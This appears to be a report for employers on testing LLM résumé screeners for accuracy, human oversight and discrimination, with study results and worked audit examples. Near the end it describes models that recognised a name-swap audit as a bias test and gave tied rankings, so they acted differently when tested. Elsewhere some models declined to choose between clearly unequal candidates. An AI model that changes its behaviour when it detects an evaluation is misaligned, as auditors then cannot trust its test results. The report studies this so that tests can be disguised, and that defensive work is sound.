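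Showing the source text beside each of the model's claims can make them quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies outside hiring, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If the model credits an applicant with three years of SQL, a link to the relevant line lets the reviewer check that in seconds. Rejections more often depend on something the model did not find. No single line can prove that a skill is absent, so the reviewer still has to read the whole résumé, or at least the passages most relevant to the missing requirement.

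Warning reviewers that the system makes errors leads them to check more details, but does not necessarily improve their choices. In the hiring experiment *Check the box!*, 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard with three planted errors per job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". For the first job, people who had read a warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. They did not choose significantly more of the right applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly.

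The wording of such briefings may matter as well. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent longer on each application when they had the less accurate tool, but Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also said the more accurate tool had performed "very well" and the other "well". The recruiters may have reacted to this wording more than to the difference between 85% and 75% accuracy.

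Employers often require a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the system. This makes it easier to agree, so it seems fairer to require a reason for either decision. The evidence that requiring reasons improves decisions is weak. In the hiring experiment *Check the box!*, a third group read that they were responsible for the decision under European law and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They did not check more or choose better than the control group. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues ran another hiring experiment, *The application of AI in digital HRM*, and found that stressing responsibility did not change the strength of the link between careful searching and good selection. In aviation, by contrast, an earlier flight-simulator study found that people who were responsible for their overall performance checked the automation more.

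None of this evidence covers writing a reason for each file, which is more demanding than a general announcement. A useful reason names a requirement and the evidence for or against it, such as "requires automated testing; the only project described has none", so that a second reader can check it against the résumé. "Not a strong fit" or a paragraph copied from the model gives that reader nothing to check.

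Asking reviewers to question the model's assumptions may work better than giving them a blank box. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of writing with AI, found that asking people to examine the assumptions behind an AI's plan reduced overreliance without increasing mental effort. The review form could ask what assumptions lie behind the model's marking a requirement as unmet, although nobody has shown that the result carries over to hiring.

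### Planted errors, rotation and workload

An employer can measure how attentive a reviewer is by adding files whose correct outcome it already knows to the review queue. It might take 20 past applications from people who clearly met the criteria, label them as rejections, and scatter them among the real ones. Reading them takes one hour. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer can catch an obvious error without reading carefully. The employer also needs to include correctly rejected files to see how often the reviewer overturns them, and must keep all the planted files out of the real shortlist and the email queue.

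Researchers use simpler versions of this in hiring experiments. Wilson and colleagues included an unqualified fifth candidate as an attention check, and Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed a simple one. These checks reveal inattention, but neither study tested whether planted files make reviewers more attentive. Studies of industrial process control, which *Check the box!* cites, found that people who experienced a system's errors in training relied on it less afterwards.

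Twenty planted files are too few to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to 50% to 70%. A small employer can pool results from several reviewers, or add a few planted files to each vacancy and combine the results over a year.

The case for rotating reviewers rests more on reasoning than on experiments. If one person reads every rejection for a vacancy, that person's blind spots affect all the applicants, and nobody notices. Rotation lets the employer compare reviewers on similar files, although a newcomer may know less about the job. Having two people review together is a poor substitute, because crews in a flight-simulator study were as prone to automation bias as single pilots. Two reviewers should therefore record their judgments separately.

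There is also little evidence on workload. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application in the second half of the main task, but their accuracy hardly changed. Each had only 44 applications, meant to take an hour, so this is weak evidence about accuracy in the sixth hour of reading rejections. An employer could start with a limit of 80 files a day, which is four hours at three minutes each. At that rate, one reviewer would need almost four days for the sample of 300. The limit is too high if accuracy on planted files drops towards the end of a session.

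### When the model passes a case to a person

Some systems let the model abstain, passing the case to a reviewer without a verdict. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) applies similar caution to candidate screening by distinguishing fairly certain rankings from less certain ones. A person who would need 100 hours to read all 2,000 applications would need 20 hours if the model abstained on 400 of them, or 40 hours if it abstained on 800.

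Suppose the model would wrongly reject 40 qualified people if it had to decide every case. With abstention, 30 of them fall among the 400 uncertain cases and 10 among the confident rejections. A reviewer who recognises 70% of qualified applicants passes 21 of the 30 and wrongly rejects the other 9. Nobody reviews the 10 confident errors. Abstention therefore reduces wrongful rejections from 40 to 19, but it makes the remaining errors in the confident group harder to find, so the random sample has to include that group.

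Abstention also makes some applicants wait for a busy reviewer while others move ahead. Those who wait may include many people with unusual careers or foreign qualifications. If the reviewer runs out of time and the software rejects whoever is left, these applicants are rejected because the model was unsure about them. The employer needs a rule that keeps their applications open until someone has read them.

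A model may also fail to recognise when it should abstain. Castleman and colleagues distinguish an unjustified selection, in which the model picks the weaker of two candidates, from an unjustified abstention, in which it declines to choose although one is clearly better. Unjustified abstentions waste the reviewer's time. The researchers also found that models did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified, even though abstaining was the right response.

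An employer can instead use ordinary software to select which applications a person reviews. The software could score each application several times and send a person any whose scores fall on both sides of the cutoff. This catches unstable scores, but not an error that recurs in every run, such as a score based on a résumé with a missing job.

The model can also give the second opinion, after a person has decided. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) tested this in the selection of scientific papers for literature reviews, and the LLMs flagged studies that the human screeners had wrongly excluded. In hiring, a reviewer could judge each candidate first, then look again at those where the model disagrees.

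### Why the override rate proves little

Participants at an ICO roundtable said a key challenge was showing that human involvement is more than token. The override rate alone can't show this, because it depends on both the system's errors and the reviewer's behaviour. Employers may still be inclined to offer it as proof, because their software already records it. If a share e of recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer overrides a share H of the wrong ones and a share F of the correct ones, the override rate is eH + (1 − e)F. Very different values of e, H and F can produce the same rate.

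| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overturned (H) | Right ones overturned (F) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model, careful reviewer | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Imperfect model, reviewer who approves everything | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imperfect model, perfect reviewer | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Imperfect model, reviewer who overrides at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Planted files separate these cases because they measure H and F directly. Blind second readings, by a colleague who hasn't seen the scores, also help. If the colleague would put forward 10 of 200 applicants whose rejection the first reviewer approved, someone should examine those 10 files.

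A fault in the system can show whether reviewers catch its errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare service with the help of a risk score. Because of a software glitch, they had seen miscalculated scores. Their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, which suggests that they compensated for the error in some cases. An employer that discovers a scoring fault can make the same comparison and check whether its reviewers overrode the faulty scores more often than the sound ones.

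Activity logs are easier to collect but are a weaker measure. They show whether someone opened a file, but not whether they read it. In *Check the box!*, people who opened more pages and spent more time on the applicants' details tended to choose better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Malin and colleagues also found better selection among people who searched more, and among those who looked at all the applicants about equally often. But conscientious people may both read more and judge better, so forcing everyone to click more might not improve decisions.

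Setting a target for how often reviewers override the system would be a mistake, because they can meet it by rejecting good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment outside hiring, participants answered first and could then switch to the recommendation of an AI they knew to be 85% accurate. When they had reason to care how they looked to others, they followed the AI less often and their accuracy fell from about 81% to 78%. The answers they kept instead of the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time.

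## How can an employer test whether the model picks qualified people?

An employer has to test separately whether the model picks qualified people, because a test for equal treatment does not show this. If an employer chose 100 of its 2,000 applicants by lottery, men and women would be chosen at the same rate over many vacancies, and so would every ethnic group. But if 200 of the applicants were qualified, only about 10 of the 100 chosen would be qualified, whereas a perfect system would choose 100 qualified people.

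Vendors have rarely published validation studies. Castleman and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Raghavan and others, who looked at 18 companies selling algorithmic pre-employment assessments and found that only one had published any.

### What counts as a right answer?

An employer can compare the model's judgments with those of its recruiters, with the qualifications in the job description, or with how people later perform in the job.

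Agreement with recruiters is the easiest to measure, because the employer already has their past decisions, but it is a weak standard. Dell'Acqua's freelance recruiters were right about 72% of applications when they worked without a tool. A model that was always right would agree with them only 72% of the time, less often than a model that copied all their mistakes. Checking whether the model picks the people the employer hired in the past has the same flaw. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports limited agreement between GPT-4 and recruiters on real résumés, but we can't tell from that which of them was right. Disagreements are still worth collecting, because someone who knows the job can read those résumés and decide which judgment was right.

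A test against stated qualifications avoids this problem because the tester fixes the right answer in advance. If two résumés are the same except that one lacks a required skill, the model should prefer the other. However, a model can pass such a test while applying criteria that have little to do with the work. For example, if an employer requires five years of experience when four would be enough, a model that enforces the requirement still passes.

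Predictive validity is how well a selection score forecasts later job performance. Employers care most about this, but it takes the longest to measure because they have to hire people and wait to see how they perform. They also never learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### A test with a known right answer

Castleman and colleagues developed a paired-résumé test, which checks whether a model's judgment changes as it should between two résumés that differ in a known way. They collected 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, and used language models to split each one into required and preferred qualifications. The language models then wrote a base résumé with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. Removing one, two or three required qualifications at random produced weaker versions, and adding one, two or three preferred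 qualifications produced stronger ones. For a programming job, a weaker version might leave out SQL and a stronger one might mention Docker.

The researchers showed these pairs to nine models in random order. A model could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The result is the share of pairs in which it chose the better one:

V = (1/N) × Σ I(P(c⁺, c⁻) = c⁺)

N is the number of pairs, c⁺ is the more qualified candidate, c⁻ is the less qualified one, and P(c⁺, c⁻) is the model's choice. The indicator I equals 1 if the model chose c⁺ and 0 otherwise, so declining to choose counts as a failure.

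The paper calls this share "criterion validity", but "correct-choice rate" is a clearer name. Occupational psychologists use "criterion validity" for the relationship between a selection score and an outcome such as job performance, usually expressed as a correlation. A vendor that advertises a criterion validity of 0.96 from a paired-résumé test has therefore shown nothing about how well the people its model selects will do the job.

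The table shows the correct-choice rates. The researchers created one set of résumés with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the table gives a range, the lower figure comes from Claude's résumés.

| Model | One difference | Two differences | Three differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
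| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Most of the models did well when the candidates differed in three qualifications. The results for a single difference probably matter more, because many applicants for a competitive job are likely to be similarly qualified.

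Guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4o mini declined to choose in 93% of its errors and rarely preferred the weaker candidate. Llama 3.1 8B did better on pairs with one difference, but it chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. Averaged over the whole table, Llama 3.1 8B picked the wrong person in roughly 18% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in roughly 2%. GPT-4o mini is therefore safer if a person reads both files whenever the model declines to choose. If the software instead picks at random in those cases, the better candidate loses half of them. An employer should therefore count wrong choices and refusals separately.

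Scores were lower on real résumés. The researchers took anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, added any missing requirements, and then removed or added qualifications as before. For software engineering jobs, the average correct-choice rate across the nine models was 9 percentage points lower than on the artificial résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92%, GPT-5 from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. On artificial résumés for nurse practitioners, the average was 6 points lower than for software engineers, so an employer that hires nurses can't rely on a vendor's results for software engineers.

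Where the applicant mentions a qualification also seems to matter. Models chose correctly in 66% of cases when the difference in qualifications appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé, compared with 83% when it appeared elsewhere. However, the 66% figure is based on only 28 pairs.

Some of the answers counted as correct are debatable. In one pair, the job required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose, which the researchers counted as an error. But the second candidate may have met the requirement through experience, in which case it was reasonable to treat the two as equal.

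The test also simplifies the choice. The better candidate always has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, but real applicants often have different strengths. If one knows SQL and the other knows automated testing instead, the employer can't use the test to judge who should win without first deciding how much each skill is worth. Castleman and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

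The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and many products now run on newer ones. Chen and Xiao ran a similar test in September 2026, but on small models of about the same age. They had each model score the candidates separately, and counted how often the stronger candidate got the higher score. For the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, this happened in 78% of pairs, but in only 62% when the researchers left out the chat formatting that the model expects around its instructions. An employer would normally never see this formatting.

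### Scores, verdicts and checklists

Roy and colleagues tested four open models in November 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. They used 14 job descriptions from India, ranging from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job they selected three required and three preferred qualifications and created a résumé that met the requirements. They then made versions that each lacked a different combination of the required qualifications, and others that each added a different combination of the preferred ones. This gave 15 résumés per job and 210 in total. Each model judged each résumé 20 times.

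The table compares three of the six forms of judgment the researchers tested. For each form, it shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the model's average judgment fell after they removed requirements. A lower average verdict means the model shortlisted the candidate less often.

| Model | Requirements removed | Verdict | Grade (1–5) | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | One | 1 | 9 | 12 |
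| MiniMax-M3 | Three | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Three | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | One | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Three | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Three | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores usually reflected a missing requirement better than verdicts did. For the backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score was 72.0 for the original résumé and 59.5 for the one without any of the three requirements, but the model shortlisted both every time. An employer that saw only the verdicts would not know that the model had scored the two résumés differently.

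This table counts a drop of half a point as a success, so it does not show that the scores are fair or useful. The researchers also estimated how much each qualification affected each model's scores. When the backend engineer's SQL experience was missing, GPT-OSS-120B deducted about 20 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 4. When automated testing was missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave about 2 points more. The job description listed both skills as requirements, so the models determined how much each one counted.

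A checklist, where the model only has to mark whether each qualification is present, only partly solves this problem. All four models reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added, but the share of removed requirements they detected as missing ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Overlooking a missing requirement helps unqualified applicants and does not directly cause wrongful rejections. But if only 100 people can go forward, an unqualified person may take a qualified one's place.

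The cutoffs that best matched the models' own verdicts ranged from 53 to 73, but these are not necessarily the right cutoffs for an employer. MiniMax-M3's cutoff of 53 would pass the backend engineer who met none of the three requirements and scored 59.5 on average. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cutoff reproduced the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of only about 80%.

When comparing two résumés directly, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. The paper reports a difference of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last. Castleman and colleagues showed their pairs in random order, which stops this bias from favouring either candidate overall but also hides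 it. An employer that uses comparisons should run each pair in both orders and pass it to a person if the model's choices conflict.

Experts in these fields compared original and edited résumés, with the changes highlighted, and gave fifteen sets of answers. Of their 186 judgments, 80% matched the order intended in the answer key. This suggests that the key is open to some dispute, so if a model departs from it in a few per cent of cases, those choices may be defensible.

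### Testing the system before launch

The employer should start with a job analysis, in which people who know the job write down what it requires and what counts as evidence for each requirement. They also need to decide which requirements are mandatory and what happens when a candidate lacks one. Otherwise, as with the backend engineer, the model will in effect determine how much each requirement matters.

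Next, an employer could build a test set by taking 60 past applications from people who clearly met the criteria, removing their names, and creating weaker versions by deleting one, two or three of the required qualifications. Two people who know the job should separately judge which version in each pair is better, and the employer should discard any pair on which they disagree. Résumés from 60 different people are much more informative than 60 versions of the same five résumés.

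The files should be in the format applicants would submit, such as PDF or Word. Roy and colleagues did not test the extraction of text from résumés, so their results can't show whether that step dropped a job from a résumé. The extraction software's average error rate is only a rough guide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that software with slightly more errors overall may be preferable if it rarely loses a mandatory qualification.

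The employer should also count how many of the 60 qualified applicants the system rejects, because comparing candidates in pairs doesn't measure this. A model that scores the better candidate 65 and the weaker one 55 ranks them correctly, but it rejects both if the cutoff is 70. If the system rejects 3 of the 60, the estimated rate of wrongful rejection is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

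The employer should run every file through the model several times and record each result, not just the average. Roy and colleagues averaged 20 judgments, which smooths out random variation, but a real applicant is usually judged only once. If a qualified applicant scores above the cutoff in 15 of 20 runs, the average may also be above it, yet the applicant has a one-in-four chance of rejection in a single run.

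**Changed wording and layout.** The employer can rewrite the test résumés as Chen and Xiao did. With one model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, scrambling the layout changed the outcome of 47% of comparisons, polishing the text with AI changed 40%, rewriting it as paragraphs changed 38%, and padding it changed 25%. Some of the changed outcomes may have corrected a mistake, so the employer should measure how often the system is right with each version as well as how often its answer changes.

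The employer also needs to test how the wording of the instructions affects the model's choices. When Castleman and colleagues used instructions that a person had rephrased without changing the meaning, Gemma 3 12B's correct-choice rate fell from 96% to 69%, mainly because it more often declined to choose. GPT-5 stayed at 94%. If small changes in wording have a large effect, the employer should be especially reluctant to let recruiters write their own prompts.

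**Choosing the cutoff.** A lower cutoff rejects fewer qualified people but gives recruiters more files to read. Suppose tests produce these estimates for the vacancy with 2,000 applicants, 200 of whom are qualified, and a person spends three minutes reading each file that passes.

| Cutoff | Qualified applicants rejected | Unqualified applicants let through | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 54 | 10 hours |
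| 70 | 24 | 180 | 18 hours |
| 60 | 8 | 450 | 32 hours |

Lowering the cutoff from 70 to 60 saves 16 qualified people from rejection and adds about 14 hours of reading, or less than an hour per person saved. Many employers would probably accept the extra reading if they saw it put this way. The employer should choose the cutoff using one half of the test set and check it on the other half, because a cutoff fitted to a small set of résumés will look better on those résumés than on new ones.

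An employer can also run the system on a real vacancy and store its judgments without showing them to the recruiters, who decide as they did before. The system's mistakes then don't affect any applicant. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know which judgments came from the system should read the applications on which it and the recruiters disagreed. A real vacancy includes the untidy files and clearly unsuitable applicants that constructed test sets tend to lack.

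The trial also gives the employer evidence that is hard to get after launch. During it, recruiters may hire some people the system would have rejected, and the employer can see how well they do the job. Once the system's rejections take effect, the employer will rarely hire such people.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Castleman and colleagues highlight results below 95% in their main table, but they do not argue that 95% is good enough for a real employer. They point out that no minimum standards exist for these tools, so the employer has to choose its own pass marks. It should write them down, with reasons, before it sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to justify whatever score the system got.

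Suppose the employer decides that the system may reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, which is 10 of the 200. The employer could justify this limit by giving recruiters the same test files without the scores. If the recruiters reject 12% of the qualified applicants, a system that rejects 5% is an improvement, but if they reject 2%, the system is worse. The limit could also depend on what happens after a rejection. An employer that has a person read every rejected file can tolerate more errors than one that sends the rejection email automatically.

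A test may be too small to show that the system meets the employer's standard. In a test with 60 qualified applicants, the system must reject none of them for the employer to be 95% confident that it wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of qualified people. If it rejects one or two, it may still be good enough, but the employer needs a larger test to find out.

### Do the people who get through do better?

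The closest field evidence on LLM screening comes from teacher recruitment. Awuah and colleagues compared screening by people, by people with help from GPT-4, and by GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 alone raised later hiring success by 11 percentage points (73%) over screening by people, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 26%. Help from GPT-4 did not improve people's results because they disregarded its recommendations.

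This is serious evidence that an LLM can screen better than people, and that adding a person can remove the benefit. But it covers only one occupation, and it measures success in the hiring process rather than in the classroom. A higher success rate among those who get through also doesn't show how many good applicants the model rejected. An employer can't assume that its own system, with different criteria and a different cutoff, would do as well.

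The largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

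Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, counting applicants who never received an offer. Among applicants who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. The recruitment firm's own recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

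In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that only some of the hires had performance records, so the evidence is weaker for productivity than for retention. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm.

Very little of this carries over to résumé screening. The AI asked questions and collected information, while people made the decisions. A screening model collects no new information and judges what the applicant has already written. The initial screening also took place before the random assignment, so the experiment says nothing about the people who failed it. Even for interviews, Jabarian himself thinks that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

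*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt how much any model can learn from a résumé. Recruiters drew up shortlists for four technical jobs. Some saw only résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw a report on an AI-led interview. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. A second experiment, in a live hiring process, found a difference of 20 percentage points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

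In the second experiment, about 21% of the candidates who completed the AI interview listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether candidates had shown any proficiency. A paired-résumé test treats every claim on a résumé as true, so a model could pass it perfectly and still put forward many people who lack skills they claim.

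Résumés were least informative for junior jobs. Using past data from the recruitment platform, the researchers tried to predict who would pass the final interview. They measured how often the prediction ranked a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed, where guessing would score 0.5. With conventional information about the candidate and the job, the score was 0.62 for junior jobs and 0.78 for others. Adding the AI interview raised it to 0.79 for junior jobs and 0.86 for others. A drawback of requiring the interview is that about three quarters of the invited applicants did not complete it. Two of the researchers work for micro1, the company that sells the interview system, and the study has no data on job performance.

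An employer can look for evidence of predictive validity by having the system score the original applications of past hires, then comparing the scores with their later job performance. This needs many hires. If the correlation is 0.3 among 50 people, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so the score could be almost useless or very good. With 300 people, the interval narrows to between 0.19 and 0.40. Few employers hire 300 people for the same job, so most would have to ask the vendor for a study covering several customers with similar jobs, and check that it measured job performance and not just who got hired.

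## How can an employer test for discrimination?

A screening system that usually picks qualified people may still treat some groups worse than others. An employer can test for this by comparing how often applicants from each group advance in real data. It can also change a name or another sign of group membership on a résumé and check whether the system's judgment changes. Either test can miss discrimination that the other would find.

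### Comparing selection rates

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who go forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants in the running example belong to group A and 800 to group B. If 72 people from group A and 28 from group B go forward, the selection rates are 6% and 3.5%, and group B's impact ratio is 3.5 / 6, or 0.58. If the rates had been equal, group B would have had 40 of the 100 places.

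American federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, a guideline that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues quote the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

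The ratio does not show whether chance could easily have produced the gap. To check that, the employer divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. In the example, p is 5% and the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the difference of 2.5 points is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 1% of such vacancies.

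| Employer | Group A forward | Group B forward | Impact ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 72 of 1,200 | 28 of 800 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| Small employer | 6 of 100 | 7 of 200 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Very large employer | 1,200 of 20,000 | 1,080 of 20,000 | 0.90 | 2.6 |

The small employer has the same ratio as the first employer, but chance could easily explain its gap. The very large employer satisfies the four-fifths guideline, yet its gap is probably not due to chance. An employer should therefore look at both figures.

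Even a gap that chance can't explain is only a reason to investigate. Group B may have included fewer qualified applicants, or one of the criteria may exclude its members without being necessary for the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under American civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also notes that the Trump administration is attacking the law on disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful. To find the cause of a gap, the employer can calculate the rates after each stage. If group B loses most of its applicants at a yes-or-no question on the form, the language model is not the cause.

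Equal selection rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose group A has 1,200 applicants, 120 of them qualified, and group B has 800, 80 of them qualified. The system puts forward 60 people from A and 40 from B, which is 5% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. If all 60 from A are qualified but only 20 of the 40 from B are, a qualified applicant had a 50% chance of being put forward in group A and a 25% chance in group B. An employer would find this only by testing the system on applicants already known to be qualified or unqualified, and comparing how often it rejects qualified people in each group.

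### Combined characteristics and missing data

An employer that checks race and sex separately can miss discrimination against people of a particular race and sex. In this invented example, 500 people from each of four combinations of race and sex apply, and 100 of the 2,000 go forward.

| | Men forward | Women forward | Total forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 20 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 50 of 1,000 |
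| Black applicants | 30 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Total | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 100 of 2,000 |

Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and White applicants. But Black women and White men are selected at only two thirds the rate of Black men and White women. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, because each of these four groups is half the size of the groups defined by sex or race alone. Splitting applicants further, for example by age or disability, soon leaves too few people in each group for a useful comparison. An employer with few vacancies would need several years of data or the vendor's records.

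Many applicants don't state their race or sex, which makes each group's selection rate uncertain. Suppose 60 of 1,000 known members of group A and 38 of 700 known members of group B advance, along with 2 of 300 people who gave no answer. Among the known applicants, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.90. If all 300 belonged to group B, its selection rate would be 40 of 1,000 and the ratio would be 0.67. The employer can't tell which ratio is closer to the truth, but the very low selection rate among those who gave no answer is also a warning sign. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish that rate.

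European law also limits what employers may do with such data. The GDPR gives special protection to information about ethnicity and health, but not sex or age. The EU AI Act at first allowed only vendors of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias. A July 2026 amendment extends this permission to employers that use AI systems, and to systems outside the high-risk category, subject to safeguards such as restricting access to the data and deleting it afterwards. Employers still depend on applicants to provide the information.

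### Changing a name and keeping everything else

For the second test, the employer makes two versions of each résumé that differ only in the name and runs both through the whole system. The employer should use many names for each group because a single name can also suggest social class or age.

Suppose the employer tests 500 pairs. In 470 of them, both versions get the same result, in 20 only the version with a group A name goes forward, and in 10 only the version with a group B name does. The selection rates differ by 2 percentage points. If names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about 10% of the time, so the employer needs more pairs to be confident.

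If the 30 changed results had split evenly, the average effect would be zero, but 30 people might still have got a different result because of their names. The changes might instead be random variation between runs, which the employer can check by running each version twice under the same name. If about 30 results in 500 still change, there is no sign that the names are responsible.

The employer should also check that its test can detect discrimination. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) added disparities of known size to some of their results and checked whether their analysis found them. It reliably found the large disparities, but not the smallest. An employer could subtract five points from every group B score in a copy of its data and see whether the test detects the difference.

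Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, and the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also ranked the applications equally when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Such a tie does not show how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical. The researchers therefore used a disguised test in which the four candidates differed in quality, but each racial group had equally strong applications overall. An employer can also disguise a test by scattering the altered résumés among ordinary ones.

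### What a name test cannot find

Changing the names on résumés shows only how the system reacts to names. Suppose the model marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. This may exclude many women who took time off to raise children, but a résumé with the gap gets the same low score under a man's name. Comparing the selection rates of men and women might reveal a large difference that the name test misses.

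Removing names before screening doesn't remove all signs of a person's background. A résumé may mention a women's college, a mosque's youth group or an award for Black engineers. Castleman and colleagues tested the effect of names and of awards or organisations that state a candidate's group. They used pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to choose neither. Models generally chose one of the two more often when awards or organisations stated the group than when only the names suggested it. An employer that hides names should therefore also test the effect of memberships, schools and awards.

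**Age.** It is hard to change an applicant's age without changing anything else. Moving a graduation date back by 20 years either adds 20 years of experience or creates a 20-year gap. The employer can delete the dates from one version of a résumé and keep them in the other, or give both versions the same recent experience and add older jobs to one. Neither method isolates age perfectly. Comparing selection rates by age is easier if the employer has the applicants' dates of birth.

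**Disability.** Selection rates are hard to compare for disability because few employers know which applicants are disabled, the numbers are usually small, and the category combines very different conditions, such as deafness and depression. An employer can instead run a paired test, using two otherwise identical résumés, one with a disability-related award or membership and the other with a comparable item. Glazko and colleagues used disability-related honours in this way in 2024, and found that a GPT-4 screener tended to give a lower rank to résumés that mentioned them. This doesn't show how a system treats a long absence for medical treatment, which the employer would need to test separately.

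### Why studies of language models disagree

Early studies mostly found familiar kinds of discrimination. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan reported that three models used to match résumés to job descriptions favoured names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and women's names in only 11%. These models produced similarity scores rather than written verdicts. Other early results were mixed. Roy and colleagues report that a large 2025 experiment found that several LLMs gave higher scores to women's names and lower scores to names associated with Black men.

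In another 2025 study, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in tests without realistic context but failed when the tests included details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

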